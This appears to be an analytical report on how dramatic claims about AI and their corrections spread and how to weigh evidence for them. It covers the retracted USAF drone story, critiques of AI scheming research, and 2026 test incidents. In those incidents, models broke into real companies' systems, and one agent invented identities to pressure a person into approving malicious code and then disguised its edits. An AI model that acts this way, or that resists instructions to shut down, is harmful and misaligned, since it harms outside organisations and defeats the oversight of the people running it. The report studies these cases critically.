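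The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out the problem with "153" in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper. He also agreed with Carol Ting that one shouldn't sort papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether a single repeat experiment passed a threshold for statistical significance, because a true effect can miss the threshold by chance. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the repeated effect instead, papers with stronger replications still had fewer citations, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.057).

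A commenter on the post pointed out that if replicators choose papers that are either famous or surprising, fame and unreliability can appear related in their sample even if they are unrelated in science as a whole. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say they chose these three projects because the projects had objective rules for picking papers, which reduces this concern but doesn't make the 80 papers typical.

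*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) reported a more encouraging result for citations, finding no relationship between how often a paper was cited and how likely it was to replicate. However, papers that received more media attention were less likely to replicate. The study estimated replicability with a machine learning model instead of repeating each experiment. The media result is more relevant to AI claims, which mostly spread through news and social media.

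*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14% on average, with the decline growing over time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data ended in 2019, one to four years after the failures became public, which may have been too early to show such a decline, or their dataset may have been too small. Scientific corrections therefore seem to have a slow, modest effect.

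### Attention to retracted papers

A retraction is a stronger correction, since the journal formally withdraws the paper. Retracted papers receive significantly fewer citations afterward, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note, but public attention shifts faster than citations do.

In *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (2022), Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát compared online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers with mentions of unretracted papers from the same journals. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, including from news outlets. Around the time of the retraction, people mostly discussed the retraction itself, because interest in the findings had already run out.

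At that point, acknowledgment would look high, since most mentions included the correction. Overlap could still be low, because many people who had read about the findings months earlier would have stopped following the subject. Some of the people the findings reached early on also hadn't believed them, since tweets about papers that journals later retracted were more critical than tweets about other papers.

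### Chatbots that repeat checked claims

People increasingly ask chatbots whether a story is true, so corrections need to reach chatbots too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal quarrels. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, both before and after it had published fact checks on the subjects involved.

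The later errors show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it, but they don't show that fact checks make no difference. Measuring that difference would require asking the same chatbot the same question before and after publication and comparing the error rates. A count of 39 would be alarming out of 50 answers but much less so out of 5,000. Full Fact also asked about claims known to be false or fake, which probably lead to more mistakes than everyday questions do.

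### When a widely seen claim does little harm

Reach measures how many people saw a claim, and many of them may not have believed it or cared. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025) studied 91,452 posts on X with notes that raters had found helpful. About 5% contained AI-generated material, such as fake photographs. These posts were more likely than the others to go viral, but slightly less believable and less harmful. About 30% of them were about entertainment, compared with 17% of the other posts.

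An AI model rated believability and harm in a sample of 3,000 posts, so these ratings are predictions, not measured effects. The AI-generated posts may also have spread further simply because they came from accounts with more followers. According to the study's summary, they tended to come from smaller accounts, but in its results those accounts averaged about 951,000 followers, compared with 586,000 for the others. Both could be true, since a few very large accounts can raise an average, but a reader can't assume that the posts went viral in spite of small audiences.

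Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, looked more closely at possible consequences. They examined 112 false claims that Full Fact had investigated and that involved, or might have involved, AI-generated or altered material. People in Britain had seen the claims tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, for these reasons:

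| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| The topic was unimportant | 19 |
| It was only slightly inaccurate | 17 |
| Believers lacked the means or the motive to act on it | 6 |

The other 46 had real potential for harm, such as encouraging violence or helping scammers take people's money. These are also judgments, and some came from people at Full Fact, which has an interest in showing that false claims matter. That makes their finding that most of the claims were fairly harmless more convincing. Harm can be serious even when it affects few people. In one of the cases, only one person was at risk of abuse.

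## What happened to the corrections of well-known AI claims

In June 2023, news outlets around the world reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its human operator in a simulation. The Air Force soon denied the story, and the officer who had told it took it back. Corrections rarely come this quickly from the people best placed to know, so the case gives some idea of how much a correction can do under good conditions.

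### The colonel's story

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's May 23–24 conference in London. On May 26 the society published a long summary of the event, with three paragraphs on Hamilton's talk, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI*. Those paragraphs appeared under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

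In the story, an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites in a simulation, and a human operator had to approve each strike. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed. Because the operator sometimes said no, the drone killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

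The story makes sense only if the drone can fire unless the operator says no. The summary doesn't make this rule clear, and a "final go/no go" from a human sounds more like the drone has to wait for a yes. Suppose the drone finds ten sites, earns a point for each one it destroys, and the operator approves seven. If it has to wait for a yes, obeying earns seven points and killing the operator first earns none, because nobody is left to approve a strike. If it can fire unless it hears a no, obeying still earns seven, but killing the operator first earns ten.

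Some reporters noticed problems of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* asks whether the operator had approved the attack on himself. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* asks why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. These problems were good reasons to ask for details, but they didn't prove the story false, since people do design simulations badly.

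The story was also easy to believe. The Air Force was preparing to load autonomous flying software into six F-16s, as Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) describes, and Hamilton was involved in the project. Industry leaders had just signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

### How it reached the headlines

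The summary got little attention until May 31, when people began posting screenshots of it. Many of these posts didn't mention the simulation, according to Sandboxx. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that told the whole story in five short sentences and mentioned the simulation only in the attached screenshot.

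On the evening of June 1, Vice published an article headlined "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". It got tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4. The headline has all five features on the coding sheet described earlier: a death, a danger, an act against a person, a frightening tone and a machine that rebels.

Vice's headline included the word "simulated". TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* did not, and anyone who read only that title would think somebody had died. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone ‘Killed’ Human Operator During Simulation Test* mentions that many reports described a real death. Channel 4 writes that there was never any suggestion of a real death, which is true of Hamilton's story but not of every retelling. The correction therefore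 had to tell some people that nobody had died, and everyone that there had been no simulation.

The Guardian's *AI-controlled US military drone ‘kills’ its operator in simulated test* (2023) first appeared without a denial. About an hour later, the newspaper added one well down in the text and changed "killed" in the opening sentence to "decided to 'kill'", but kept the headline. DroneXL (2023) mentions that the Guardian had been unable to get a comment from the Air Force but leaves out the denial, so its writer probably used the first version. DroneXL's article still had no correction in December 2026, three and a half years later.

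### The denial and the thought experiment

Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, denied the story, telling the news site Insider that the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that people seemed to have taken Hamilton's comments out of context. On June 2 the Royal Aeronautical Society added a note to its summary, in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force didn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

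The two explanations do not fit together well. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which is hard to read as hypothetical in any context. His own explanation, that he misspoke, is more convincing. Full Fact could not find out who came up with the thought experiment. The War Zone pointed out that the Air Force headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked.

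A denial from an organization with a reputation to protect is fairly weak evidence, and Hamilton may have been under pressure to retract. But his talk was the only evidence for the simulation. Channel 4 concluded that there was no evidence the simulation had happened and strong evidence that it had not, which seems right.

The correction came seven days after the summary, two days after the first viral screenshots and less than a day after Vice's article. Any of these intervals can be called the delay, so delays in different cases are comparable only if they are measured from the same stage.

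### Who heard the correction

Fact-checkers also responded quickly. *Did An AI-Controlled Drone Kill Its Operator In A Simulation?* (Atienza, 2023) appeared on the afternoon of June 2, and Full Fact published its own check the same day. *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (Dillard, 2023) examined an Instagram post that showed Vice's headline.

Fact-checkers didn't all give the same verdict on the story that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, rated it "False" for PolitiFact, while Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) rated it "Missing context". Tuquero was judging whether the drone had killed its operator, while Reuters took into account that an official really had told the story. A researcher who collected only claims rated "False"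 would find this one through PolitiFact but not through Reuters.

Reuters found Instagram users still posting the story after the clarifications, one of whom wrote "Literally, Skynet". Some of the posts used Vice's original headline, which Vice had already changed. People who saw only a screenshot of the original article would not have seen the correction. Tuquero checked a video, posted on June 2, of a man telling the story as fact. The post identified him as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco. She could not establish when he had recorded it, so he may not have known of the correction.

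By June 4, Axbom (2023) had seen people refer to the story in writing and in talks, and attributed this to its shock value. Sandboxx wrote a few weeks later that most people had ignored the correction. Neither source gives numbers, and people who write about a false story probably notice those who still repeat it more than those who quietly dropped it.

One small comparison is possible. The technology site Slashdot posted the claim as *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test* and the denial a day later as *Air Force Denies Running Simulation Where AI Drone 'Killed' Its Operator*. The number beside the title, which appears to be the comment count, is 212 for the claim and 54 for the denial:

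54 / 212 ≈ 25%

The denial could have had as many readers as the claim and still drawn only a quarter as many comments. Both posts were on the same site, so their potential readers were much the same, and many of them had probably said what they had to say when they commented on the claim the day before.

Several outlets corrected their text but not their headline. The Daily Wire added an editor's note under its original title. TweakTown still had its headline about a dead official in May 2026, with the denial near the end of the article. The War Zone, however, rewrote its headline. The surviving uncorrected versions seem to be mostly old pages and screenshots, not new articles that present the simulation as fact. If so, the false story has lasted partly because nobody corrected the old copies, and not only because people prefer it to the truth.

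### Five corrections side by side

The other four cases differ in how wrong the original claim was. Kevin Weil of OpenAI described published solutions to ten Erdős problems as new. The 95% figure for failed AI pilots counted organizations that had never run a pilot. It is unclear whether the viral Moltbook posts were the agents' own idea. The blackmail result was accurate, but many retellings left out the conditions of the test.

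| Case | Delay | Who corrected it, and where | Recorded reach of the claim | Recorded reach of the correction | Does it still circulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone | One to seven days | The Air Force, in the press; Hamilton, in the summary | Tens of thousands of interactions for Vice's article | No total; a quarter as many Slashdot comments as the claim | Yes, in old headlines |
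| Erdős problems | Days | Thomas Bloom and rival researchers, on X | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Weil withdrew it, and later articles treat it as a mistake |
| 95% of AI pilots | Days | Outside critics, in articles and posts | No reliable figure, but it worried investors | No reliable figure | Yes, people still repeated it in 2026 |
| Moltbook | About a week | Security and AI researchers, in news stories and papers | No total | No total | Partly, since some papers treat the posts as spontaneous |
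| Blackmail test | None, since the conditions came with the result | Anthropic, in its system card | 10 million views for one video about the experiments | No reliable figure | Yes, without its conditions |

The corrections all came quickly, so speed alone can't explain why their outcomes vary. There was no delay for the blackmail test, and people still retell it without its conditions.

The gaps in the reach columns are a bigger problem. The one large figure for the blackmail test is a video's view count, which doesn't show how many people came away with the wrong idea. No case has comparable view counts for both the claim and the correction.

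### Do embarrassing corrections travel further?

Corrections may spread when they are good stories themselves, for example because they embarrass a rival, and stall when they only add back a condition the original claim left out. In the Erdős case, Demis Hassabis, who runs OpenAI's competitor Google DeepMind, replied to Weil's post with "this is embarrassing". That gave OpenAI's critics a joke to share, and Weil deleted the post. The correction to the blackmail story only adds back the conditions of the test and embarrasses nobody. The testers' record of the TaskRabbit story is also dull, and Yuval Noah Harari still left out the testers' help when he told the story in 2024.

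The 95% figure is harder to explain this way. A basic counting mistake is embarrassing for a famous university like MIT, and people who sell AI had good reason to enjoy it, yet others kept repeating the figure. Saying that a mistake about denominators is too dry to be funny risks making the explanation circular, because any correction that fails to spread can be called dull afterward. To avoid this, someone would have to judge how attractive each correction is without knowing how far it spread.

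The drone story also counts partly against the explanation. Its correction embarrassed Colonel Hamilton, and writers joked about it. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* suggests that he may have watched *The Terminator* a few times before the conference. Many outlets covered the retraction, but the story was still circulating on Instagram afterward and the old headlines stayed up. Embarrassment might lead people to report a correction without leading anyone to stop using the original claim.

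A correction can also work without humiliating a rival. Another user corrected Kevin Barreto's claim about problem 333 within hours, though Barreto was an undergraduate, not a competitor's vice president. Anybody could check this correction, like the one to Weil, by looking up an old paper. But nobody outside the Air Force could check whether it had run a simulation, and even experts can't be sure who was behind many Moltbook posts.

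Ease of checking is therefore a rival explanation, and there are others. Hassabis has a large audience, so his reply may have spread because of who he is. People correcting Weil could also quote his post, so the same readers saw both the mistake and the correction. And Weil could delete his post, whereas Hamilton had no control over thousands of screenshots. The Erdős case has all of these advantages, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered.

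The drone case also suggests that an attractive correction can introduce new mistakes. After mocking Hamilton, Gizmodo raises the possibility that the test did happen and the government is hiding it, though it admits there is no evidence for this. Tom's Hardware also leaves open whether the simulation took place and asks what the Air Force could gain by backtracking. A cover-up is a better story than a man misspeaking, and it lets readers go on believing the original claim.

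Five cases are too few to decide between at least four plausible explanations. The report includes these cases because they are famous, which probably makes corrections look less effective than they are. When a reply stops a false claim within minutes, the claim never becomes famous and nobody writes about it. The cases also leave out false claims that nobody ever corrected, which makes corrections look more common than they are.

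### A study that would settle it

No public dataset seems to track both claims about AI and their corrections. Neither the AI Incident Database nor the large Twitter study of true and false news does this. Researchers could pick out the notes on posts about AI from X's public Community Notes data, but these would not include corrections in newspapers or on other sites.

A better study would choose its claims before anyone knew which would become famous. Researchers could take a random sample of new posts and headlines about AI each week for a year, including many that hardly anyone saw. Coders who didn't know how far each had spread would rate the wording of each claim and correction, and another group would judge whether the claim was true. Platforms would need to supply hourly views for the claims and corrections, and ideally the overlap between their audiences. Six months later, the researchers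 would check what share of new mentions of each claim included the correction.

Researchers would still need an experiment to tell whether a correction spread because it was embarrassing or because the corrector was famous, since the two often occur together. They could write two equally accurate corrections of the same claim, one that only supplies the missing fact and one that also mentions who got it wrong, and show each participant one of them at random. If 20% of people would share the plain version and 25% the embarrassing one, about 1,100 participants per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would have to repeat this with dozens of claims, because the result for any one claim could depend on who looked foolish.

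A month later, researchers should also test whether the corrected claim still influences people's thinking. For the drone story, they could ask, "What has the Air Force learned from testing armed AI drones in simulations?" Some people who enjoyed and shared the joke about the colonel might still answer that the drones attack their operators.

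## Judging whether a widely shared claim is true

Colonel Hamilton's drone story was false because the Air Force had not run the simulation. The story also resembled a film and spread because it was shocking, but neither of these things made it false. Philosophers call it the "genetic fallacy" to reject or accept a claim only because of where it came from or why people believe it.

Many people made this mistake in July 2026, when they dismissed an announcement from OpenAI as marketing. OpenAI said on July 21 that models it was testing had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the news, though some may have come from people arguing that it wasn't marketing.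 Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes similar replies on Bluesky, including one that called the story "basically a marketing pitch".

Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI described it, without knowing whose model was responsible, and had also contacted law enforcement, so a marketing stunt would have needed Hugging Face's help. OpenAI may well benefit when its models look powerful, but that motive could explain only how it described the attack, not whether the attack happened. Platformer's columnist, who calls the marketing theory ridiculous, discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, which is a reason to check the column but not to reject it.

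### When popularity was the only evidence

Explaining how a claim spread can remove a reason to believe it. Suppose a reader raised their estimate that a claim is true from 30% to 46% because it was widely shared. If they then learn that it would have spread just as widely if it were false, they should return to 30%. The estimate shouldn't fall to zero, because nobody has shown that the claim is false.

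The same explanation makes no difference to someone who has read the transcript. Readers can check whether they have independent evidence for a claim by setting aside who shared it and how many people agreed, then looking at what remains. Nothing remains for the viral Moltbook screenshot of a post that never existed, but the attack on Hugging Face is still supported by separate accounts from the attacker's owner and the victim.

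The source of a claim matters when the evidence is somebody's word. Hamilton's retraction badly damaged the drone story because his talk was the only evidence for it. The retraction would have mattered much less if the Air Force had published logs of a simulation.

### Evidence of misbehavior

Someone judging a claim that an AI system misbehaved can look for six kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Why it helps |
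|---|---|
| Full transcripts | An excerpt can leave out the prompt that produced the behavior |
| Number of runs | One failure in 5 runs is very different from one in 5,000 |
| A control condition | It shows whether the behavior depends on the supposed cause |
| Tests of other explanations | A model that is confused or playing a part can write the same words as one that is scheming |
| Replication by outsiders | They may notice mistakes, and they have different interests |
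| Cases from ordinary use | A test can create conditions that customers never meet |

Few claims come with all six items, especially in their first week, and a missing item doesn't make a claim false. Which items a claim needs depends on its wording. "A model did this once" needs little more than an authentic transcript. "This model tends to do this" needs many runs and a control, like the version of the blackmail test in which no model attempted blackmail. "Customers are in danger" needs evidence from ordinary use, or a good reason to think the test resembles ordinary use.

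### The apes that seemed to talk

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming often lacks such evidence, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Summerfield and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

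Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. To tell the difference, the researchers needed to count how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense, and they hadn't. The researchers were also attached to the animals. Francine Patterson, who taught a gorilla named Koko more than 1,000 signs, called herself Koko's mother.

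The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, and decided to document every session. The videos showed that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realizing it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" repeated a request for an orange and had no grammar. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published these results.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar problems in research on scheming:

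- **Anecdotes.** People cite vivid single cases, such as GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, as firmer evidence than the original researchers intended.
- **Missing controls.** In a study of models playing chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which could simply have been bad moves. In another study, researchers told a model to answer some questions wrongly, and it did. That could just show that models follow instructions.
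- **Weak theory.** Researchers have not agreed on what would distinguish scheming from following confusing instructions.
- **Human traits.** Some researchers write that models "know" when someone is testing them, because the models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. But a program that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

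They illustrate the theory problem with a model that is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. They consider this equivalent to a model that wavers between finishing its work and obeying an order to shut down, though nobody would call the dessert result a threat to humanity. The comparison shows how much of the alarm can come from the story around a test. But the consequences also differ, because a model that sometimes ignores an order to shut down is a problem even if it is only confused.

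Summerfield and colleagues also point out that most of the studies come from a small, close group of people who expect very powerful AI soon. They see this as a reason to use better methods, since a control can expose a mistake whatever the researchers hoped to find. Rejecting the studies because of who wrote them would be a genetic fallacy. Summerfield and colleagues don't dismiss scheming, and say they want stronger evidence because the risks deserve to be taken seriously. They also praise some of the research. In one Anthropic study, for example, the model had reason to expect retraining in one condition but not in the other, so the researchers could see what difference that expectation made.

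### When one example is enough

Defenders of scheming research accept much of this criticism. They agree that a claim about how often a model misbehaves needs a control, because researchers can get a model to do almost anything by asking. But they think controls matter less for other claims.

A single success can be good evidence for a claim about what a model is able to do. If a model breaks into a well-protected server, for example, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. People can still overestimate how sophisticated an act was, as they did when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan.

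One real example can refute a claim that a model never does something. Suppose a company says that its model always stays within the systems it has permission to test. A single authentic run in which the model attacks somebody else's system proves the company wrong, even if the next 10,000 runs go well. That run doesn't show that such attacks are common. An example also refutes only the claim as worded. If a model attempts blackmail when it has no ethical option, that refutes "it never attempts blackmail" but not "it never attempts blackmail when it has an ethical option".

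Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the argument that anecdotes are enough evidence when the concern is worst-case behavior. They respond with the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we could tell which only from a pattern of such calls. Both the argument and the response can be right, because one bad call shows that the player can make bad calls but not that the player cheats. Likewise, one harmful run can show that a model did something harmful without showing why.

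The sharpest disagreement is about words such as "wants" and "pretends". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose own desires we can learn little about from watching him play a gangster. Defenders reply that the comparison supports using such words, because the words describe the character. The helpful assistant that customers talk to is also a character, so its tendencies matter regardless of what lies behind it. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs, since it means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver does not. The words seem acceptable as shorthand if researchers also report what the model did. But a character's behavior in one scenario may not predict its behavior in another, so researchers need to test several.

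### Models that entered real companies' systems

Some of the most dramatic claims of 2026 turned out to be true. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

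Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Google confirmed three more in September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

| Company | What its models did | When the company confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face | July 21 |
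| Anthropic | Entered outside systems in four incidents | July 30 (three) and September 9 (one more) |
| Meta | Exploited a weakness in another company's systems | Early August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | September 18 |

Anthropic's account of what happened in the incidents has held up better than its explanation of why they happened. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that they were on the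 real internet, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

The new explanation rests partly on experiments with Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious code to a public software library. During the incident, the model clearly labeled about 1% of the evidence it received as coming from the real internet. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be real.

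The researchers also restarted the run from several points after editing what the model had just seen. At one of these points, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, which rose to about 88% when the researchers added signs that the system was real. It acted outside the test in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When they added a line stating that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the code by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

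These comparisons make simple confusion a less likely explanation, because the model could recognize the evidence and often continued anyway. They don't show that it was knowingly lying about its surroundings, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Repeated runs also undermined a reassuring anecdote. In July, Anthropic reported that its newest model had stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers reran parts of that incident, the model usually continued its attack, so the original stop may have been luck. Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped as soon as it recognized that it had entered real companies' systems. That may be true, but without repeated runs it doesn't show what the model would usually do.

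How often the behavior occurs depends heavily on which runs are counted. The three incidents reported in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, but many of those runs may never have given the model a reason to attack a real system. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. None of these figures measures ordinary use, because the models were told to hack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

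### What one investigation leaves open

In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It had studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth than the others. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

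Anthropic didn't find Claude covering its tracks in the four incidents it examined, so claims that it did are false. The claim that Claude never hides what it does is also false. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate exercise in July in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. An agent running on Mythos 5 invented several identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code, and when somebody challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

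AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Finding no cases in 44 runs doesn't prove that the other five models never do this. If their true rate were 7%, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing no cases in 44 independent runs (0.93^44). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI warns that mistakes in some of its prompts may have encouraged the behavior, and that it can't say how likely the behavior is elsewhere. At the time, AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

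AISI's report partly meets the call for replication by outsiders. The testers were independent of Anthropic and used a different exercise, but they tested the same model. AISI researchers had urged more caution about claims of scheming a year earlier, so the report is harder to dismiss as the work of people who always expect the worst, though it would still need checking.

### Ten articles from one report

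Most people learned about Anthropic's incidents from news stories. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) and *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) both reported what Anthropic had disclosed the day before. If Anthropic had been wrong about the number of organizations, both articles would probably have repeated the mistake, so together they are hardly better evidence than the disclosure alone.

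Suppose a claim is 10% likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 9, and a careful investigation is four times more likely to support it if it is true than if it is false. One supportive investigation raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Ten independent investigations that all support the claim would multiply the original odds by about a million (4^10), making it practically certain. Ten articles about a single investigation should leave the reader at about 31%, because they all report the same evidence.

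An article is stronger evidence if the reporter checked something. Osmonbekov asked Meta about a story another outlet had broken, and the company confirmed it. Readers can ask what each article would still establish if its main source were wrong.

Articles can also add mistakes to a true report. The word "cage" in Chan's title suggests an escape, but Anthropic had written that Claude didn't deliberately try to leave its test environment. The word fits OpenAI's models much better, because they did break out of their test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw.

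Separate events can share a cause. The testing firm Irregular ran the exercises in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google got online. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta blaming a "misconfiguration by Irregular", and the firm told Sabin that the same security problems caused the Google case. The companies' confirmations are good evidence that several developers' models will attack real systems under such conditions, but weaker evidence about how models behave elsewhere, because the conditions were so similar. The AISI incident and the attack on Hugging Face add more evidence because they began in different test environments.

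### Believing too readily and dismissing too readily

Many dramatic claims are false, but people who dismiss them all will miss real warnings. Suppose that 20 out of 100 dramatic claims about AI are true, and that 15 of the true claims and 8 of the false ones have a record that outsiders can check.

| Rule | False claims believed | True claims dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | 80 | 0 |
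| Dismiss everything | 0 | 20 |
| Believe only claims with a checkable record | 8 | 5 |

Asking for a record leads to the fewest mistakes, 13 in total. But if dismissing a true warning does 30 times as much damage as believing a false one, this rule results in 158 units of damage (8 + 5 × 30), compared with only 80 for believing everything. Some people conclude that they should accept weaker evidence when a danger is grave.

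Summerfield and colleagues reject this because letting the stakes influence how people read the evidence encourages groupthink, and because weak claims damage the whole field's credibility. Their answer is convincing as long as deciding what to believe stays separate from deciding what precautions to take. A company that considers a claim only 5% likely can still check its internet connections because of it, without telling anyone that the claim is true. The five true claims without a record can also stay "unverified" instead of becoming "false".

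Believing a claim too readily can also lead people to take the wrong precautions. Someone who thinks Claude wanted freedom might look for secret plots, even though closing the connection would have prevented the incidents Anthropic found. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope also made it stop in 90% of reruns when the reminder came right before its next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

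A true claim is easy to dismiss when it sounds like science fiction. The resemblance is a fair reason to suspect an anonymous screenshot, since people who invent stories borrow from films. It is a weaker reason to doubt a well-documented claim. A real incident may resemble fiction because the model imitated fiction, as the Moltbook agents may have done. One person told Platformer's columnist that OpenAI's model had merely learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". If so, that would explain the attack on Hugging Face but would not make it less real.

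Suspicion about motives can be reasonable too. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* found it hard not to see Anthropic's disclosure as marketing, partly because Anthropic emphasized how well its latest model had behaved. But the analysts called it marketing "as well as a cyber incident", questioning the presentation without denying the event. That suspicion looks more reasonable after what the reruns showed about the model. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt. That theory fits the Google case badly. Google had judged that its incidents didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only after a newspaper found out. So a company's silence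 is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, when it had no evidence that its own models had done anything similar. It found the first three incidents by the following day.

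## How selective sharing shapes what AI researchers believe, and what reduces it

AI researchers can check only some of their beliefs about the field against the sources. Most of those beliefs come from results and arguments that other people chose to share. Because that selection can be skewed, a community can be badly wrong even if every claim its members share is true.

Suppose 200 teams test whether a chatbot lies to its operator, and each team runs the test 20 times. The chatbot lies in 5% of runs, but some teams see more lies than others by chance. Every team publishes an accurate report. People share only the reports of three or more lies, because the others are dull.

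| Lies in 20 runs | Teams | Do people pass the report on? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | No |
| 1 | 75 | No |
| 2 | 38 | No |
| 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |

The 15 reports that circulate describe 48 lies in 300 runs, or 16%. Someone who reads them all and averages them correctly will think the chatbot lies three times as often as it does. Another community that shares only the reports of no lies will hear from 72 teams and conclude that the chatbot never lies, even though nobody in either community has said anything false.

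Neither community knows how many teams ran the test. If the chatbot lied in 16% of runs, about 128 of the 200 teams would have seen three or more lies, not 15. Bigger tests would also help. If each team did 200 runs, almost none would find a rate as high as 15%.

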